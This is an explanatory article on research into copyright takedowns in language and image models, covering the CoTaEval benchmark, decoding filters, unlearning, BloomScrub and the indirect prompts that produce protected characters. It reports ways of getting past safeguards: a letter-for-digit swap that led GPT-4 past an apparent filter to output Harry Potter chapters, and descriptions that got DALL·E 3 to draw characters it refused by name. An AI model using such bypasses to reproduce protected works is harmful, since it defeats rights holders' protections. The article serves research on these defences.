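# The Princeton POLARIS Lab's research on copyright takedown and regurgitation in generative models

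## What is a copyright takedown for a generative model, and why did the lab study it?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or video on request. Companies train them on very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright, and the models sometimes output passages or pictures that closely match their training material, which researchers call regurgitation. A copyright takedown is any step a company takes after training to stop a model from producing output too similar to particular works, for instance because a novelist objects to finding whole pages of their book in a chatbot's answers. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* and warned that it has no formal legal meaning. They call the works that a model must not reproduce "blocklisted content".

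Some products already had a rough version of this. GitHub's Copilot, which completes programmers' code, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code. If they match or nearly match, Copilot doesn't show the suggestion.

The paper came out of the POLARIS Lab, Peter Henderson's research group at Princeton University. The lab also produced a second study that year, *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, in which He, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned from text to famous characters in images and video. Henderson has a law degree and a doctorate in computer science, both from Stanford, and teaches in Princeton's computer science department and its School of Public and International Affairs, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Peter Henderson*. In the course *Artificial Intelligence,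 Law, & Public Policy* (2024), he asked students how much verbatim regurgitation should be acceptable, a question that draws on both fields. Both papers are collaborations, chiefly with the University of Washington. Weijia Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer of Washington and Yangsibo Huang of Princeton worked on both, and the character study also had co-authors at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Southern California.

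### Memorization and retrieval

A protected text can reach a model's output by two routes. One is memorization, the storing of training material in the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be pieces of words.) During training, software compares the model's prediction at each point in a document with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* uses an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which a model prompted with "Twinkle twinkle" will most likely continue with "little star". The model reproduces the nursery rhyme because the original words are the most likely continuation, even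 though nobody deliberately stored them.

A nursery rhyme is easy to guess, so a stranger sentence is a better test of memorization. Noam Chomsky wrote "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, so its meaning gives little help in predicting its words. Meta's Llama 3 had more or less memorized it. The Copyright Office reports that when researchers tested the model, it gave "green" a probability of 20% after "Colorless" and gave every later word more than 90%.

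The companies and the copyright owners gave the Office opposite answers about whether a generative model contains copies of its training data. Google denied that it does, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. A trade association of news publishers replied that the effect is the same as retention, whatever the mechanism. The scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann try to resolve the disagreement by arguing that the patterns a model learns range from abstract to very specific, and that a pattern at the specific end is the memorized text itself. OpenAI and others also called memorization rare, and Meta cited a study that put the rate for one model at about one percent. The Office observed that one percent of such a large training set may still be a lot of text. A takedown doesn't depend on resolving these disputes, because it deals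 with the model's output.

The other route is retrieval. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search what a newspaper reported this morning. The system finds the article and adds its text to the model's input, and the model copies three paragraphs into its answer. Engineers call adding retrieved text to the input retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can copy an article this way even if it was not trained on it. Wei and colleagues note that short snippets like those search engines display are permissible in the United States, but reproducing whole pages may not be. The New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft involves both routes, and IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) includes retrieval among the acts the Office thought could infringe.

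The distinction matters because a fix for one route may not work for the other. Even if a company removed every trace of an article from a model's weights, its search tool could still retrieve the article.

### Facts, similarity and fair use

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts expressed. Wei and colleagues cite two US Supreme Court decisions for this, *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) and *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). A good takedown therefore has to stop a model from reproducing protected text without stopping it from stating the facts in that text. In their example, if a blocklisted news article mentions that Barack Obama was the 44th president, a model should not recite the article, but it should still be able to say who the 44th president was.

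Infringement depends on substantial similarity, meaning whether one work is close enough to another's protected expression. No fixed number of copied words decides this. In *Harper & Row*, a few hundred words from a long autobiography were too many because they were the heart of the book. The words don't have to match, either. One publisher put out a Star Trek version of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with new text and pictures, and a federal appeals court held that it was not fair use. Henderson and co-authors measured the raw overlap between the two texts at 0.04, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so software that only counts matching words would not have flagged the book.

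Fair use is the American defence that permits some copying without a licence. Judges consider four factors case by case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. The results can be hard to predict. In two cases from 2020, the same video-game company had reproduced athletes' tattoos on their digital likenesses. Its conduct was much the same in both, but it lost on fair use in one and won in the other.

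### The argument of *Foundation Models and Fair Use*

Henderson, Li and colleagues applied this law to AI in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), a year before the two Princeton studies. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt for many purposes.) They warned machine-learning researchers, who had long relied on fair use, that its protection was not guaranteed.

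The argument starts from the distinction between a model's purpose and its training data. Training a model on novels so that it can judge how alike two passages are is probably fair use, since nobody would buy that model in place of a novel. A model that writes prose is different because its output can substitute for the original. In the extreme case, a model reliably reproduces an entire book, which raises the question of how offering it to the public would differ from redistributing the book. Most real models fall between these cases, with some outputs close to the training data and most not. The close outputs weaken the fair use defence, especially if they compete in the market the original was written for.

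Henderson and colleagues concluded that a company's safeguards would help decide whether courts treat its model more like Google Books or more like Napster, which helps explain the lab's interest in them. Google scanned whole libraries for Google Books and still won on fair use, partly because readers see only small portions at a time. A determined person could perhaps piece a book together from the snippets, but Google had made this difficult and had not designed the service for it. The file-sharing services of the 2000s fared worse. LimeWire had its users tick a box promising not to infringe, but the court did not regard that as a meaningful effort to prevent infringement.

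The analogy to the file-sharing cases is imperfect because those cases were about a service's responsibility for copying by its users, whereas a model produces the copy itself. The paper says that technical measures will not, and should not, automatically make a deployment fair use. Still, the cases give a company a reason to care whether its safeguards work.

The team also tested how much protected text the models of the time would reproduce. The results are now dated, but they explain much of the lab's later work. Prompts made from random snippets of books rarely produced long verbatim passages. Models reproduced popular books more readily, and several continued the opening of a Harry Potter novel word for word for a page or two. Using handwritten prompts that contained only the author and title, the team got all of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* out of ChatGPT in two exchanges. *Harry Potter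 and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out accurately for three pages before the text drifted into paraphrase.

GPT-4, then new, stopped after a few tokens of the same novel, possibly because OpenAI had installed a filter. So the researchers added an instruction to replace every "a" with a 4 and every "o" with a 0. The model then produced the first three and a half chapters, correct apart from the swapped characters. This came to about 7,000 words, compared with about 1,000 from ChatGPT, and the researchers took the difference as a sign that the risk may grow with a model's size and ability. Two models and one novel are weak evidence of a trend, particularly as GPT-4 could also handle twice as much text at once. The finding about character swaps is more solid. If there was a filter, it looked for exact text, and swapping two letters for numbers was enough to get past it.

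The researchers also prompted OpenAI's Codex models with one-line function headings from the Linux kernel. Less than 1% of the time, the output overlapped with the original code by more than 20%, as measured by a plagiarism detector. Those matches had an average overlap of more than 45%.

The problem persists in later models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, even though their makers had added safeguards against such extraction.

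### A takedown with no file to delete

The word "takedown" comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. Section 512 of the act deals with infringing copies that people post online, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps. The copyright owner sends the website a notice that identifies the work and gives the copy's location, often a web address. The site promptly removes the copy or blocks access to it, and tells the user who posted it. If that user sends a counter-notice, the site restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner has gone to court. Sites don't have to take part, but those that do, and that meet the act's other conditions, get a safe harbor, which means they owe no damages for what their users posted.

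Very little of this applies to a generative model. A memorized chapter is spread across the model's weights rather than stored as text in one place, and the model generates it again whenever someone finds the right prompt. Deleting the chapter from the training set doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it, and training a new model without it can be extremely expensive. The company has to change the model's behaviour instead. It can give the model standing instructions, check the output as it is generated, or try unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the text. With any of these methods, the company must decide what counts as too similar before anyone has seen the outputs.

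A second difference shaped the lab's first study. When a website deletes a news article, the facts in it are still available elsewhere, but an imprecise change to a model can remove the facts along with the sentences.

A company might also honour every takedown request it receives and still gain no protection under the act. According to Henderson and colleagues, the safe harbor for hosting covers material stored at a user's direction, and text that a company's own model generates doesn't obviously qualify. They cite a case in which Amazon's algorithms had selected copyrighted material for its site, and the trial court was not persuaded that the safe harbor applied. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, but given the uncertainty, they advised filtering output before any complaint arrives. They also suggested that lawmakers could create a new safe harbor for companies with strong enough safeguards.

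A company can reduce these problems by training only on material it has permission to use, as Adobe has done with image models, but permission is hard to secure. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that licenses the posts on Reddit, the discussion site. Some of those posts will infringe copyright, for instance because a user pasted in a magazine article, and tracing the origin of every post is nearly impossible. The company may learn of the infringement only when the finished model outputs the article. Openly licensed material is also a problem, because many open licences require credit to the author and models seldom give it. Training only on permitted material also doesn't stop a model from reproducing copyrighted material that it retrieves while answering a question.

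Wei and colleagues note that legal scholars often want takedowns alongside licensing schemes that pay creators, and they don't present takedowns as a complete solution themselves. They first asked a narrower question, whether a takedown can work in a large language model at all. To answer it, they built CoTaEval, a test that measures whether a method keeps blocklisted news articles and books out of a model's output, and how much knowledge and speed the model loses as a result.

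Characters require a different test because there is no passage to match. A new image can show Mario in any pose and at any size without copying an existing picture, and he will still be recognizable as Nintendo's character. Luxi He and colleagues studied how easily users can generate a protected character with an image or video model, perhaps without naming it or even wanting it, and how well companies' safeguards prevent this.

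## Can a language model be stopped from reciting a text without forgetting its facts?

For CoTaEval, Wei and colleagues took texts from two existing collections, NewsQA and BookSum. NewsQA pairs CNN articles with questions and answers, and BookSum pairs book chapters with summaries. They blocklisted 1,000 articles and 500 chapters. To make copying likely, they ranked the texts by how well Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, could predict their wording.

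In the similarity test, the model gets the opening of a text and continues it, and software compares the continuation with the original on eight metrics. Two measure the longest unbroken match, in characters and in words. Five detect near-duplicates. One of these adds up every matching run of more than three words, and another counts the single-character edits needed to turn one passage into the other. The eighth metric converts both passages into vectors to compare their meaning. The main score, the win rate, is the chance that a method's output is less similar to the original than another randomly chosen method's, for a random example and metric.

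To test knowledge, the researchers ask the model questions about the news articles and score its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. For books, they have the model summarize chapters. They repeat both tasks with questions and chapters from outside the blocklist, which can show whether a takedown method also harms other knowledge. They also run two general tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers.

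To test retrieval, the researchers put the whole blocklisted text in the prompt. To test memorization, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the articles for three passes to make sure it had learned them. They left books out of the memorization test because the model needs a chapter in its prompt to summarize it, so any copying might come from the prompt.

### The methods

The simplest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. The researchers tried six and reported the best, a prompt from Microsoft's Bing Chat forbidding content that "violates copyrights for books, news articles, or song lyrics". The instruction only helps if the model can detect that it is reciting protected text.

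Three other methods change how the model picks each token. A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, which is used to calculate the token's probability. Top-k perturbation adds random noise to the 50 highest scores, so the memorized token sometimes no longer ranks first. It needs no blocklist, but the noise affects everything the model writes.

MemFree, which Daphne Ippolito and co-authors proposed earlier, uses a blocklist. It splits the blocklisted texts into overlapping sequences of a fixed length n, called n-grams, and stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. When the model picks a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a stored n-gram. If so, it tries the next most probable token, and so on until one passes.

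R-CAD, short for reversed context-aware decoding, looks beyond exact matches. It searches the blocklist for a passage $c$ that resembles the prompt $x$. If it finds one, it runs the model twice for every token, with the prompt and with the passage, and samples from

$$y_i \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})\big]$$

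Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, which was 3 in the main test. Suppose the word "Belize" has a logit of 5 given the prompt alone and 9 when the model is also given an article about a storm in Belize. Its new score is 4 × 5 − 3 × 9 = −7. A word with a logit of 4 in both cases keeps its score of 4 and now ranks above "Belize". The formula penalizes whatever the article makes more likely, including the article's facts.

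Unlearning changes the weights themselves. Write $\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$ for the loss, which is high when the model predicts the text $x$ badly. Ordinary training lowers it. Unlearning uses a forget set $D_F$ of $n_F$ blocklisted articles and, usually, a retain set $D_R$ of $n_R$ articles that the model should still handle normally. Gradient ascent simply raises the loss on the forget set, by minimizing its negative:

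$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = -\frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{x \in D_F}\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

Gradient difference and KL minimization do the same but add a term to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Gradient difference keeps training normally on the retain set. KL minimization penalizes the new model, with weights $\theta'$, for predicting the retain set differently from the original. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)

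$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = \mathcal{L}_{GA} + \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{x \in D_R}\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \mathcal{L}_{GA} + \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{x \in D_R}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{l \le |x|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})\big)$$

Preference optimization doesn't raise the loss on anything. It swaps the responses in the forget set for ones like "I don't know", and trains on this altered set $D_F^{PO}$ together with the retain set:

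$$\mathcal{L}_{PO} = \frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{x \in D_F^{PO}}\mathcal{L}(x,\theta) + \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{x \in D_R}\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

None of the four has a term that protects the facts in the blocklisted articles.

### What happened to the copying and the facts

Wei and colleagues got these results with the model that had memorized the news articles. F1 is for questions about the blocklisted articles, and speed is relative to the unmodified model.

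| Method | Win rate (%) | F1 | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 19.6 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00× |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00× |
| Top-k perturbation | 28.9 | 3.3 | 14.7 | 0.99× |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94× |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53× |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 1.00× |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.00× |
| KL minimization | 61.4 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 1.00× |
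| Preference optimization | 66.2 | 28.3 | 33.1 | 1.00× |

Preference optimization has the best win rate, but it cut the model's F1 on the blocklisted articles by 30%. F1 fell even more on articles that weren't on the blocklist, from 40.6 to 24.7. The MT-Bench score roughly halved.

Gradient difference and KL minimization look even worse, partly because of how the researchers chose the settings. They tried 25 combinations for each unlearning method and kept the one that reduced similarity most while preserving about 40% of the original F1. Both methods ended up close to 40%, and gentler settings would presumably have preserved more facts but prevented less copying. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per method, which is a lot of computation if takedown requests keep arriving.

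Better unlearning algorithms may still remove facts along with the text, because the stated goal of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) suggests what such a model would be like by comparing models trained with and without material whose publishers had opted out of web crawling. The models trained without it recited less of the New York Times but lacked specific knowledge that came from those publications.

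R-CAD switches on only when it finds a close match in the blocklist. It stayed off during the standard question test, so its F1 was the same as the unmodified model's. When the researchers measured F1 with the right article retrieved every time, it fell to 5.7. The table therefore pairs a copying score measured with R-CAD active with a knowledge score measured with it inactive. R-CAD also runs at about half speed because it needs a second pass through the model.

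In the retrieval tests, where the news article was in the prompt, the system prompt did well on Llama-2-7B-chat, but that result looks like an exception. Its win rate was 59.1%, against 25.4% with no method, and its F1 was 54.3, against 53.9. MemFree had a win rate of 45.7% and an F1 of 47.3. Even with the system prompt, some outputs were still very close to the original. Wei and colleagues describe the larger Llama-2-70B-chat as behaving similarly, but the system prompt's win rate there was only 28.4%, far behind MemFree's 62.8%. On Google's Gemma 2, the system prompt barely beat no method, perhaps because Google hadn't trained that model to use one. On DBRX, an open model from Databricks, the Bing instruction did slightly worse than no instruction, and DBRX's own copyright instruction helped only modestly.

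### The hurricane article

One example shows how MemFree can fail on both counts. Given a CNN article about a tropical storm near Belize in the prompt, the unmodified model copied much of it. Matching runs of more than three words totaled 101 words. With MemFree, the output still followed the article sentence by sentence, but it was full of small errors such as "issueda", "disipated" and "huricanes".

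These errors result from how MemFree works. When the model is about to complete a forbidden sequence, MemFree makes it take the next most probable token, which is often a misspelling or a missing space. The text then no longer matches the forbidden sequence, so the model can go back to copying. Formatting differences can also defeat the filter. The dataset puts a space before every comma and the model doesn't, so passages that look identical to a reader may not match.

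The facts were less well preserved. "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". The forecast for Belize went from 10 inches of rain to 15, and the predicted number of named storms from 16 to 15. Errors can also appear in answers to unrelated questions. When asked how much a startup had spent over two years, the model correctly worked out $8,000 plus $4,000, but gave the total as "$12,00".

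Filtering longer n-grams does less harm to the model's recall of facts, but it lets longer runs of copied text through. F1 on the blocklisted articles was 53.5 at n = 12, almost the same as with no filter, and 47.3 at n = 6.

In another example, MemFree cut the longest match with an article on maternal deaths in Peru from 139 words to 4. Wei and colleagues point out that the output was still very close in meaning to the article, with a similarity of 0.90, down from 0.98. That could be a legal risk, but it is less clearly a failure. Any accurate account of the article's facts would score high on this metric, so the high score partly reflects facts that a takedown is supposed to preserve.

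### How much weight the numbers can bear

A method's win rate depends on which other methods it is compared with, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so a win rate of 66.2% doesn't mean that the method stopped 66.2% of the copying. On the same model and news articles, MemFree with n = 6 has a win rate of 45.7% in the main comparison but 63.0% in a side test against only the unmodified model and two weaker versions of MemFree. Win rates from the memorization and retrieval tests therefore aren't comparable. MemFree's 24.8% for memorization is low partly because it was compared with four unlearning methods.

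The memorization test also used a model that was already damaged. Training it on the articles lowered its MMLU score from 48.2 to 35.3 before anyone applied a takedown. Commercial models learn texts during much longer and more varied training, so unlearning might affect them differently. The researchers also chose the 500 questions that the fine-tuned model answered best, which favours that model before a takedown. Some of each method's apparent loss of knowledge may come from that choice.

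The blocklists were small compared with a newspaper's archive, and Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the methods scale. The Llama 2 models are also more than three years old. I would therefore trust the specific failures, such as R-CAD's collapse when it retrieves the right article, more than the ranking of the methods.

### Copying a story without its words

Most of CoTaEval's metrics measure shared wording, but copyright can also protect a novel's plot and characters. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested for both kinds of copying in *CopyBench*. For literal copying, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared its continuation with the novel's next 50. For non-literal copying, they gave it the start of a story based on an event in one of 118 books and asked for an original story. Software then counted how many of the book's other events and character names appeared.

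Llama 3 70B, before any chat training, copied nearly word for word in 10.5% of the literal tests. MemFree reduced this to 0.6% with no loss on factual questions. But it barely changed the share of stories with heavy overlap in events (6.9% before, 7.2% after) or characters (15.6% before, 15.5% after). A system prompt telling the model not to copy existing works did not reduce literal copying, which was 11.0% with the prompt.

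Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model copied less. Its rates were 0.2% for literal copying, 1.2% for events and 4.2% for characters, though its F1 on factual questions was 30.2 instead of 40.0. Meta hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference. Instruction tuning doesn't always reduce every kind of copying. In Mistral's Mixtral model, it cut literal copying but raised the rate for events from 1.3% to 2.0%.

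The event counts are rough. When Chen and colleagues had people check a sample, about a third of the events the software flagged weren't in the stories. Reusing a few names also isn't necessarily infringement. Still, MemFree barely changed either score, as expected of a filter that only checks for matching sequences.

### Later methods

Later work on unlearning often has a different goal. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on CoTaEval, built a benchmark called MUSE that counts removing knowledge, as well as verbatim text, as a success. Most algorithms did both to some degree, but they often damaged the model's general abilities and couldn't handle large removals or a series of requests. *GUARD* (2025) blocks material from a Harry Potter novel during generation, and its standard of success is a model that was never trained on the book. That standard requires more forgetting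 than a copyright takedown does. *SUV* (2025) is closer to what a takedown needs. It finds the passages of a book that a model recites and trains the model to prefer invented alternatives, while limiting changes that would affect other tasks.

Deciding what to unlearn is also difficult. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) finds that the text of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books appears in training data well beyond the official copies, so a publisher's file may be a poor forget set. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that a model can pass a standard unlearning test on a book and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction.

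The most direct successor to CoTaEval is BloomScrub, a system that does not change the model's weights. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*. They argue that one long copied passage can be enough for a lawsuit, so they evaluate each method's worst output as well as its average. BloomScrub checks the model's finished answer with a Bloom filter to find passages that match a blocklist, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. If a match is longer than a set limit, a second model is shown the copied passages and rewrites the answer. The system repeats this up to a set number of times and can refuse to answer if a long match remains. A Bloom filter sometimes reports a false match but never misses a stored sequence, so with the refusal step no verbatim match above the limit reaches the user.

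They tested this on a newer Llama model, fine-tuned on 10,000 articles from CoTaEval's news collection. The longest run of copied words in any output was 64 with no method, 106 with a system prompt, 44 with R-CAD, 30 with MemFree and 11 with BloomScrub. R-CAD nevertheless had the best win rate, 65.3% against BloomScrub's 52.7%. The win rate is an average, so a method can score well on it and still sometimes copy a long passage. On 28,000 New York Times articles, BloomScrub cut the longest run from 126 words to 11.

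F1 on questions about the CNN articles stayed at 27.7, but this is limited evidence that facts were preserved, because short answers rarely contain long quotations and BloomScrub would seldom have had anything to rewrite. A more relevant measure is a language model's rating of how much of the original's information remained in the continuation. It fell from 2.8 to 2.5 out of 5, a modest loss and far smaller than the one unlearning caused in CoTaEval. Many of the long matches that survived rewriting contained names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which a model can't paraphrase without losing the fact.

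Zhang and colleagues leave non-literal copying as an open problem, and their guarantee covers only text that still matches after the filter normalizes it. Swapping letters for digits, which got GPT-4 to output several chapters of Harry Potter, should defeat this filter too.

A blocklist can only contain works that someone thought to add. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do without one by running two models together. The "safe" model has trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and the "risky" one is an ordinary model that may have memorized protected works. For each token, the system combines their probabilities, $p_s$ and $p_r$:

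$$p^*_t \propto p_s^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\,p_r^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the mixture is identical to the risky model, and as $\lambda$ grows the safe model gets more weight. The system sets $\lambda$ to keep the mixture as close to the risky model as possible while keeping its KL divergence from the safe model within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. The system starts with a smaller budget if the risky model predicts parts of the prompt far better than the safe model does, as it might with the first line of a famous novel.

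In tests on CopyBench's 16 novels, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models and kept fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's. Running a small safe model alongside Llama 3.1 70B made generation take about 1.1 times as long.

The guarantee is looser than BloomScrub's. It limits how far the output departs from the safe model on average, and the total departure it allows grows with the maximum length of the answer, so it doesn't rule out any particular copied sentence. It also depends on the safe model's training data being clean, which is hard to ensure. And it offers little protection when retrieval puts an article in the prompt, because the safe model can copy the article too.

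## Why do image models draw characters nobody named, and what prevents it?

MemFree and BloomScrub look for runs of words that match a stored text. Image models can also copy a whole training picture, but they rarely do. Nicholas Carlini and co-authors searched for such copies in Stable Diffusion, an open image model, by generating 500 images for each of 350,000 pictures heavily duplicated in its training data. They found 109 near-copies among the 175 million results. Their method worked best on pictures that appeared at least 100 times, so removing duplicates should reduce this kind of copying.

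It does little about characters. A training set might contain a thousand different pictures captioned "Snoopy". The model learns what they have in common, such as the white body, black ears and round nose, and associates it with the name. Copyright protects much the same features. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, a case about replica Batmobiles, a federal appeals court asked whether a character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognizable wherever it appears, and is especially distinctive. Training tends to pick out the features that meet this test, because they are consistent and distinctive. The owner doesn't have to show which drawing the model copied.

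A character's features also determine what anyone may use. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie*, who has no white gloves, entered the American public domain on 1 January 2024. The gloves first appeared in cartoons from 1929, which entered the public domain a year later, but features that Disney added in later versions are still under copyright. He and colleagues explain that a picture of the modern Mickey would probably lead to an infringement claim, while one of the old Mickey would not.

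### Fifty characters and two scores

He and colleagues chose 50 famous characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Mario, Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They tested four open image models (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF), OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and the open video model VideoFusion. The most detailed results are for Playground, which made the best images.

The first score, DETECT, counts how many of the 50 characters are recognizable in the output:

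$$\mathrm{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C, I_C)$$

Here $I_C$ is the image generated for character $C$, and $d$ is 1 if GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, recognizes the character and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers asked GPT-4V whether an image contained any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the researchers also judged 200 of the images, and GPT-4V matched their majority verdict 82.5% of the time. That fell to 69% when the question named the expected character. DETECT measures recognition rather than infringement, so it could count the Steamboat Willie version of Mickey Mouse as well as the modern one.

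A model could get a perfect DETECT score by returning a blank picture. The second score, CONS, therefore checks whether the image still shows the general kind of thing the user wanted, which for Mickey is a cartoon mouse:

$$\mathrm{CONS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{C} P\big(\text{"Yes"} \mid I_C,\ \text{"Does this figure show } s(C)\text{?"}\big)$$

The phrase $s(C)$ describes the character in general terms, and a separate model estimates the probability of a "yes". Playground scored about 0.75 when prompted with the characters' names. It scored 0.33 when the researchers replaced three letters in each name at random, which gives a rough reference for a low score.

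### Indirect anchors

Playground drew about 60% of the characters recognizably when given their names. With one wrong letter in each name, it drew only 8 of the 50, and with three wrong letters, only 1. GPT-4 had reproduced Harry Potter with letters swapped for digits, but misspelling a name is not a very effective way around safeguards in an image model like Playground.

Leaving the name out works much better. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produces Mario. He and colleagues call a description or set of keywords that does this an indirect anchor, and they developed a way to find such anchors. GPT-4 first proposes 50 keywords for a character, or writes descriptions of about 60 words that don't include the name. Software then ranks the candidates. One ranking uses the image model's own text encoder, the part that converts a prompt into vectors, and scores each candidate $w$ by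 how closely its vector points in the same direction as the name's:

$$s_w = \frac{g(C)\cdot g(w)}{\lVert g(C)\rVert\,\lVert g(w)\rVert}$$

The other ranking, for keywords only, is based on how often a word appears alongside the character's name in a large collection of text. The researchers tried three text-only collections and the captions of LAION, a huge set of captioned images from the web.

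The 60-word descriptions produced about 48% of the characters. Five keywords chosen by their frequency in LAION captions did nearly as well, and twenty did better. LAION's captions were mostly a better source of keywords than the text-only collections, probably because companies train image models on captions like these. If "plumber" often appears with "Mario" in captions for pictures of Mario, the word itself becomes more likely to make a model draw him.

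DALL·E 3 also drew characters from descriptions, even though it refused prompts that contained their names. For this model, the paper gives examples rather than a count, which show that its safeguards could fail but not how often.

Someone who types "videogame, plumber" may not expect Mario, but someone who enters 60 words about a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls almost certainly does. Most of the study's prompts are closer to the second kind, because GPT-4 wrote them to describe a particular character. The results therefore don't measure how often people get a protected character by accident.

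### Prompt rewriting and negative prompts

Apart from blocking names, OpenAI's main defence was prompt rewriting, in which a language model changes the user's request before the image model receives it. Luxi He and colleagues imitated this with GPT-4 and a version of DALL·E's instructions that users had extracted from the product. They include an instruction to describe "a specific different character" with a different colour, hairstyle or other visual trait.

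GPT-4's rewritten prompt for Mario omits his name but still asks for a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. This description is an indirect anchor. Rewritten prompts for other characters seem to have had the same problem, since those that failed contained an average of 0.67 of the character's top five LAION keywords, compared with 0.39 for those that worked.

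The researchers' own addition was a negative prompt, a list of things for the image model to avoid. The models they tested are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. At every step the model predicts the noise twice, once for the prompt $P_+$ and once for the negative prompt $P_-$. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, write the combination as

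$$\hat{\epsilon} = \omega\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, P_+) + (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, P_-)$$

where $z_t$ is the unfinished image and $\omega$, the guidance scale, sets how hard the model steers. (They say that a lower $\omega$ pushes further from the negative prompt, but the formula implies the opposite.) The Princeton team mostly used $\omega = 3$, which gives three times the first prediction minus twice the second. This is the same formula as R-CAD's, with $\omega = 1+\alpha$ and predicted noise in place of word scores.

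Here are the main results for Playground, each an average of three runs.

| Negative prompt | DETECT, name as prompt | CONS | DETECT, rewritten prompt | CONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 0.75 | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 | 0.74 | 17.33 | 0.80 |
| The character's name | 23.67 | 0.76 | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| Name and ten keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Prompt rewriting alone more than halved the number of characters, from 30.33 to 14.33. The full negative prompt alone cut it to 20.67. Using both cut it to 4.33, while CONS rose from 0.75 to 0.81, probably because rewritten prompts describe the subject in more detail. Telling the model to avoid a "copyrighted character" did not help.

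The formula helps explain why a negative prompt is much weaker when the user types the name. If both prompts are just "Mario", the two predictions are identical, so the steering cancels out. The formula reduces to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \text{"Mario"})$, and the model still draws from the word "Mario". After GPT-4 rewrites the request, the two prompts differ, and the subtraction can remove what is specific to Mario while still leaving a plumber in the image.

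The combination also worked on the other open image models, cutting the count from 33 to 1.67 on Stable Diffusion XL, from 24.67 to 4.67 on PixArt-α, and from 33.67 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF. It was much less effective on VideoFusion, where the count fell from 28.33 to 11.33.

### Does the defence work when nobody names the character?

The study's best result, the fall from 30.33 to 4.33, starts from prompts that contain the character's name, so it addresses the problem in the study's title less directly than it first appears. For unnamed prompts, He and colleagues report weaker results from a separate test, which used the name as a negative prompt without any rewriting. DETECT fell from 21 to 10.33 with 60-word descriptions, from 19.67 to 12.33 with five LAION keywords, and from 28 to 20.67 with twenty keywords from a curated list.

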